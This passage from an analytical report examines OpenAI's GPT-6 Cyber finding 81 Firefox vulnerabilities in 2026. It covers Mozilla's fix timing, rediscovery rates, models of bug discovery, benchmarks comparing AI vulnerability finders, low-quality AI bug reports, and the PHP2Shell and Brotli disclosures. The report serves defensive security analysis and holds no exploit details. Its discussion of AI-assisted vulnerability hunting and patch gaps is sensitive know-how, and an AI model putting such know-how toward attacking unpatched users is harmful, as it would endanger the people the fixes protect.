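Mozilla did not fix bugs strictly in the order they arrived. Firefox 158 also fixed a sandbox escape that Mozilla itself had found in the networking code, and its bug number is more than 32,000 lower than any of Burnett's six. The Android bug fixed in Firefox 160.0.1 also has a lower number than all six, but its fix came out five weeks after theirs. Mozilla therefore fixed Burnett's bugs faster than at least two of its own. This need not mean that Mozilla gave OpenAI priority, because the older bugs may have been harder to fix, or someone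 may have recognised them as security problems only long after they were filed.

Public records would allow an estimate of how long Mozilla took to fix each bug credited to OpenAI. Bugzilla hides the filing date of a restricted bug, but public bugs with neighbouring numbers show roughly when it was filed. Firefox's public code shows when Mozilla added the patch, and the advisory gives the release date. Comparing these times with Mozilla's target of fixing high-severity bugs within six weeks would be a better test of its handling than the total number of fixes.

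### The state of the fixes in early December

Reports from the days after OpenAI's announcement suggest that Mozilla had not finished its work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported on 7 November that Mozilla had "begun" distributing updates, as OpenAI's announcement had also said. If some of the 81 were still unfixed then, OpenAI had revealed that they existed but had given outsiders little help in finding them.

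Judging by the October credits, Mozilla had probably fixed at least a third of the 81 vulnerabilities before the announcement, but the credits don't show whether it had fixed the rest by early December. On the two-week schedule, Firefox 161 was due on 24 November and Firefox 162 on 8 December, and either could contain more of the fixes. A bug that OpenAI reported on the day of its announcement would not pass Mozilla's six-week target until 17 December, so a few unfixed bugs in early December would not mean Mozilla was running late.

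There is no sign that attackers used any of the bugs fixed in Firefox 159 before the release. According to News Wire, the advisory reports no such attacks. Mozilla would have rated a bug critical if it knew of attacks using it, and it gave that rating to none of the 167, nor to the three bugs fixed in the smaller November releases. But Mozilla can only report attacks it knows about, and a careful attacker who used a browser bug against a few people might go unnoticed.

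There is less evidence about attacks after the release. On 19 November, OffSeq, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, listed one of the bugs fixed in Firefox 159, a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine's garbage collector, as not known to be exploited. OffSeq describes the wider group of Firefox bugs as "critical" but scores this one 8.8 out of 10, which counts as high on the scale it uses. The word "critical" on such sites is not evidence that Mozilla knew of attacks.

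The same listing concerns an update for openEuler, a Linux distribution that packages its own copy of Firefox. The recommended package is based on ESR 153.7. The listing appeared 23 days after Mozilla released Firefox 159, so some people who get Firefox from a distribution may have waited weeks longer for a fix than people who get it directly from Mozilla.

Mozilla usually makes the entries for fixed security bugs public after about six months, so those for Firefox 159 should become public around the end of April 2027. Outsiders could then read OpenAI's original reports and compare the proposed patches with the ones Mozilla used. They could also see which bugs were found with GPT-6 Cyber, if the reports name the model.

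## November and December 2026: whether the disclosure made Firefox users safer

Fixing a vulnerability protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, add that the attacker would also have had to find it before the vendor's own staff did. In Firefox security reports from 2012 to 2022, they could identify only 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, out of about 4,800. At that rate, 81 vulnerabilities would probably not include any that attackers went on to use. But the rate is low partly because Mozilla fixed many of those bugs before anyone could attack them, and it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The data also predate AI models that can write exploits.

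### Holley's argument that defenders can win

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, made a confident case for defenders in April, when Mozilla announced the 271 bugs it had found with Claude Mythos Preview. He argued that browser makers had never expected to get rid of every exploitable bug, and had instead tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them and even they would hesitate to waste one.

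Attackers kept an advantage because fuzzers missed many bugs that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker could spend months looking for one such bug, while the vendor had to look for all of them. If machines can find whatever people can, the vendor can search all of its code with little human effort, and the advantage shrinks. Holley also argued that Firefox's bugs are finite because its developers built it in modules that people can understand, so a vendor that keeps searching should eventually find them all.

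OpenAI then found 81 more high-severity bugs after months of AI searches. This is consistent with the claim that the bugs are finite, but it suggests that many were still left to find. Mozilla's engineers had written in May that they had not yet found them all. Firefox 159 fixed about 84 vulnerabilities a week over its release cycle, close to the 89 a week for Firefox 150 in April. Firefox 158 fixed only 39 a week, so a single release is an unreliable guide.

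A search for bugs can keep slowing for a long time without finding them all. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses simple mathematical models in which the rate of discovery falls according to a power law. This can be written as R = C/t^α, where C is roughly the initial rate, t is the time spent searching, and α reflects how much harder each new bug is to find than the one before. If a search finds 100 bugs in its first month and α is 1, it finds 25 in the fourth month and 10 in the tenth. If α is 0.5, it finds 50 and about 32 in those months.

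The same work compares an AI that searches ten times faster than people with one that is more creative (a lower α). The fast AI finds the easy bugs sooner and then slows down. The creative one finds more bugs and keeps finding them for longer, even if it works more slowly. If each generation of models is more creative than the last, Mozilla may face a new wave of bugs whenever a better model appears. Holley could still be right in the long run, but until then users' safety would depend on who gets each new model first.

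OpenAI's policy is based on the same reasoning. According to The Hacker News, the company offers its best security models to vetted defenders so that they can fix software flaws before attackers find them with AI. Defenders have less time if attackers can download an open-weight model of similar ability and remove its safeguards, which The Hacker News reports is a growing problem.

Holley acknowledged that the argument could also fail if AI writes more of a program and the code becomes too complicated for people to understand. New bugs could then appear at least as fast as tools find the old ones.

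Red Hat, a company that sells Linux to businesses, responded to Holley's post by arguing for defence in depth, which means layering protections so that one bug is not enough for an attack. Mozilla also relies on layers, such as the sandbox. If new models keep finding bugs for years, users will depend on those layers while Mozilla fixes them.

### Why another 81 bugs turned up

GPT-6 Cyber may be better at finding bugs than the models Mozilla used in the spring. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same harness and reasoning effort. GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. The largest gains were in integer overflows and logic errors.

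Models can also miss bugs in code they read. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched the core of Windows and together found bugs in 154 functions. The open-weight model GLM examined at least 113 of those functions but reported new bugs in only 13. Mozilla's spring agents may likewise have opened the right files and missed the bugs.

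Some of the 81 bugs may not have existed in April, since developers change Firefox constantly. Its public code history shows when a developer added each faulty line, but checking the older ESR branch, which dates from 2023, is quicker. If Mozilla also had to fix a bug there, the bug was already in Firefox when the spring searches began. A bug missing from that branch could date from any time since 2023.

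OpenAI may also have searched different parts of Firefox than Mozilla did. Mozilla's agents started with sandbox escapes, whereas most of the known bugs from OpenAI's Amy Burnett are in the JavaScript engine or WebAssembly. But OpenAI was not the first to search the JavaScript engine with AI, since Anthropic had started its own search there.

Finally, OpenAI may have spent more computing time. Agents do not find the same bugs on every run. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran the same search twice with each of 24 configurations. Depending on the model, a single run found on average 68% to 91% of the confirmed vulnerabilities that the two runs found together. Repeating the April search with the same model would therefore probably have found more bugs.

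| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A stronger model | Mythos Preview misses most of the 81 bugs when it searches the same files with the same tools and budget |
| New code | Developers added most of the faulty lines after the spring searches |
| Different targets | Mozilla's logs show that its agents never examined the files that contained the bugs |
| More computing time | Mythos Preview finds many of the 81 bugs when it gets more attempts |

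Mozilla could do most of this checking itself. It could give Mythos Preview, without internet access, a copy of Firefox from just before the fixes and count how many of the 81 vulnerabilities it finds. The comparison of the two Sol models makes it plausible that a better model accounts for many of the new bugs, but the Sol agents were reviewing code changes, which is easier than searching a whole browser.

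### How often separate searchers find the same bug

The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued that when one person finds a vulnerability, someone else probably will soon, or already has. If so, each fix removes a bug that attackers were likely to find. Others have argued that attackers would never find most bugs, so patching them mainly draws attention to flaws that were safer left undisclosed.

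Bug tracker records fall between these views. Atefi and colleagues found that a second person independently reported 9.27% of the vulnerabilities in released versions of Firefox, and 12.37% of those that affected only development versions. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris put the rediscovery rate at 12.7% across several products, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

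At the rediscovery rate for released versions of Firefox, other researchers would have found seven or eight of the 81. That may understate what attackers would find. Researchers can rediscover a bug only until it is fixed, and Mozilla took an average of 74 days to patch one in a released version. Attackers also have no reason to report what they find. But raw counts of duplicates can also be too high, because engineers sometimes merge entries that are not true rediscoveries. Atefi and colleagues removed cases in which Mozilla had replaced an incomplete report with a fuller one.

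Rediscovery was most common in the first few days after a report and then declined slowly. Atefi and colleagues take this as a sign that software contains a limited number of easily found bugs and others that can stay hidden for a long time. They also found that people rediscovered critical and high-severity bugs in Firefox more often than less serious ones.

AI agents probably find the same bugs as one another more often than people do. *PROBE* (2026), which covers other bugs as well as security flaws, used a list of bugs that human maintainers had fixed. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine of its runs, but only a 5% chance of finding one that Luna never found.

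Cheaper models can also find many of the bugs that AI has already discovered. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten models searched for 95 such vulnerabilities. The best model found 65 in four passes, and all ten together found about 84. Three inexpensive models together found 70 for $66.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports much weaker results for six bugs linked to Mythos Preview, in operating systems and a video library. David and Gervais gave three other models the file that contained each bug, but only six of 54 attempts found the intended bug. The models often settled too early on another plausible flaw in the same file. They had read-only access and at most 15 minutes for each stage, so a patient attacker might have done better. Neither experiment used Firefox, and the difference between their results suggests that the overlap varies greatly with the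 bugs and the search conditions.

If attackers' agents tend to find the same bugs as defenders' agents, each fix is worth more than the old rediscovery rates suggest. But agents also tend to miss the same bugs. In the code review experiment, all eight agents missed the same 23 vulnerabilities, far more than expected if their misses were independent. In *PROBE*, for the median type of bug, the findings from Luna's runs overlapped with one another about six times as much as with the bugs that maintainers had fixed.

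A skilled person may therefore still find bugs that no agent reports. This is some evidence against Mozilla's April statement that it had found no kind of vulnerability that people could find but Mythos Preview could not. It does not refute the statement, because *PROBE* tested a different model and most of its bugs may not be vulnerabilities.

Of OpenAI's 111 findings, 30 (27%) were already known, which is a rough indication of overlap. That would be two or three times the historical rediscovery rate for Firefox, but it is not evidence of overlap if OpenAI's researchers started from a list of known bugs.

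### Whether better reports reduce the work

The tests and proposed fixes that OpenAI sent probably saved Mozilla time on triage, but Mozilla's engineers still had to do much of the work of reviewing patches, adapting them for older versions and testing the release.

Mozilla has enough people to handle that work. More than 100 contributed code to the spring effort, so 81 bugs came to less than one each. In a project with two maintainers, each would have about 40 bugs and would need to fix nearly seven a week, often as a volunteer, to meet a six-week target like Mozilla's. Axios warned in March that projects with fewer resources might struggle as AI bug reports became more numerous and polished. Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 unknown flaws across open-source software.

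Many small projects also receive worse reports than Mozilla did. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, has documented a flood of well-structured AI reports that lacked working demonstrations and that nobody could verify. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey that cites Stenberg's account, explains why such reports take so long to dismiss. Maintainers used to treat clear writing as a sign that a report deserved attention, but people tend to prefer a fluent AI explanation even when it is wrong. A model may also present a flaw as new years after the developers quietly fixed it, because it learned about the flaw from the project's past changes.

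A reproducible test helps with both problems. Small projects could gain more from such tests than Mozilla does because they have fewer people to investigate doubtful claims.

With better models, more of the reports that waste time are duplicates and fewer are invalid. In the Windows benchmark, the two strongest models submitted 31 reports that added nothing new, 20 of which were valid duplicates. The other five models submitted 55 such reports, and 47 failed validation. One model's reports were all correct early in its searches, but only half were correct in the next stretch and 8% in the last. A company that keeps its agents running to find a few more bugs may therefore send maintainers mostly incorrect reports unless it checks them first.

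Fixing 81 reported bugs takes work, but the bugs existed before the reports, and a private report is better than an attack. That does not settle who should pay for the repairs. If an AI company gains publicity from finding bugs, it is reasonable to expect it to help fix them, and OpenAI went some way toward this by proposing patches. Mozilla could show how much the patches helped by reporting how many it used and whether it fixed those bugs faster than similar ones.

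### Private disclosure and the PHP flaws

OpenAI and Mozilla kept the bug details private while Mozilla prepared fixes. Disclosure went less smoothly for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Researchers reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

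Word of PHP2Shell leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the developers. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported no mass exploitation. Headlines in Security NEXT reported that US authorities had issued a warning after confirming attacks, and that signs of a PHP flaw had emerged in 2024 but it had been hard to fix.

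Firefox users went through nothing similar. Mozilla had probably fixed at least a third of the 81 bugs before OpenAI announced them, and the announcement contained little that attackers could use. The comparison favours private disclosure, but Firefox and PHP also differ in how they are updated. Firefox normally downloads its own updates, whereas administrators have to update PHP on many servers. Some companies also build PHP into their products. Security NEXT reports that the PHP flaw affected PAN-OS, the software in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, and that fixed versions came out in stages.

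OpenAI's launch also featured a flaw in Brotli, a compression library that many products share. The Hacker News gives the flaw a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. PowerShell and the Windows version of PHP both needed updates to fix a Brotli flaw, and by 28 October US authorities had confirmed that attackers were exploiting one, probably the same flaw. Keeping a report private gives developers time to write a fix, but when the flaw is in a shared library, many other companies then have to ship the fix. Even Firefox flaws are not fully secret during the patch gap.

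The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This supports fixing bugs quickly, since more people can now attempt attacks at low cost.

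But the centre also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Most victims were therefore probably not attacked through unknown browser bugs. The centre's evidence might not include spies who use such bugs against a few chosen targets, and those targets may gain the most from the 81 fixes. Everyone else benefits more immediately from installing updates promptly.

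### What outsiders can check

OpenAI chose which results to announce. It could have tried the model on several programs and reported only the most impressive searches, and outsiders couldn't tell. Bot Mutiny says that every figure in the announcement comes from OpenAI's own tests. This is slightly overstated for Firefox, because Mozilla set the severity ratings, but the total of 81 comes from OpenAI.

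OpenAI's limits on access keep most outsiders from repeating the search, but checking one claim doesn't justify giving everyone the model. Mozilla could allow a partial check at much less risk by listing the 81 bugs once most users have the fixes. Other researchers could then test how many of the bugs publicly available models can find in an unpatched version of Firefox.

Independent tests of the models are lacking, and the numbers of bugs they have found in Firefox are hard to compare because they come from very different searches.

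| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity bugs | 14 | 180 | 81 |
| Searchers | Anthropic | Mozilla | OpenAI |
| Fixes or announcement | February 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
| Known effort | Two weeks, nearly 6,000 files | Mozilla's own large pipeline | Not public |
| Earlier AI searches | Mozilla's limited trials | The searches with Opus 4.6 | All the spring and summer searches |

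The number of bugs a model finds depends heavily on whether it searches before or after other models. Suppose a browser has 100 bugs and two equally good models can each find 60% of whatever is there. The first finds 60. If the second searches after those bugs have been fixed, it finds 60% of the remaining 40, or 24. If both models tend to find the same bugs, the second finds even fewer. GPT-6 Cyber's 81 could therefore be a greater achievement than Mythos Preview's 180, or a smaller one if OpenAI spent far more on its search.

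The Windows benchmark is a fairer comparison because each of the seven models ran 12 searches with the same budget. OpenAI's Sol found 116 different bugs, Anthropic's Opus found 56, Grok found 25, three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each, and Luna found four.

Even then, the ranking depends on whether the reader cares most about cost, severity or the total number of bugs. DeepSeek, one of the open-weight models, had the lowest cost per bug, at $11. Of the bugs it found, 47% let an attacker run code remotely or gain higher privileges, compared with 20% of Grok's. DeepSeek therefore found at least six of these more serious bugs, while Grok found five, even though DeepSeek found fewer bugs overall.

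The results can also change with the harness and the code. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 found the most confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs, 160 of the 265 found by all the models combined. But 38 of the 265 were found by only one model each, so a vendor that used only the top-ranked model would still miss bugs that another could find.
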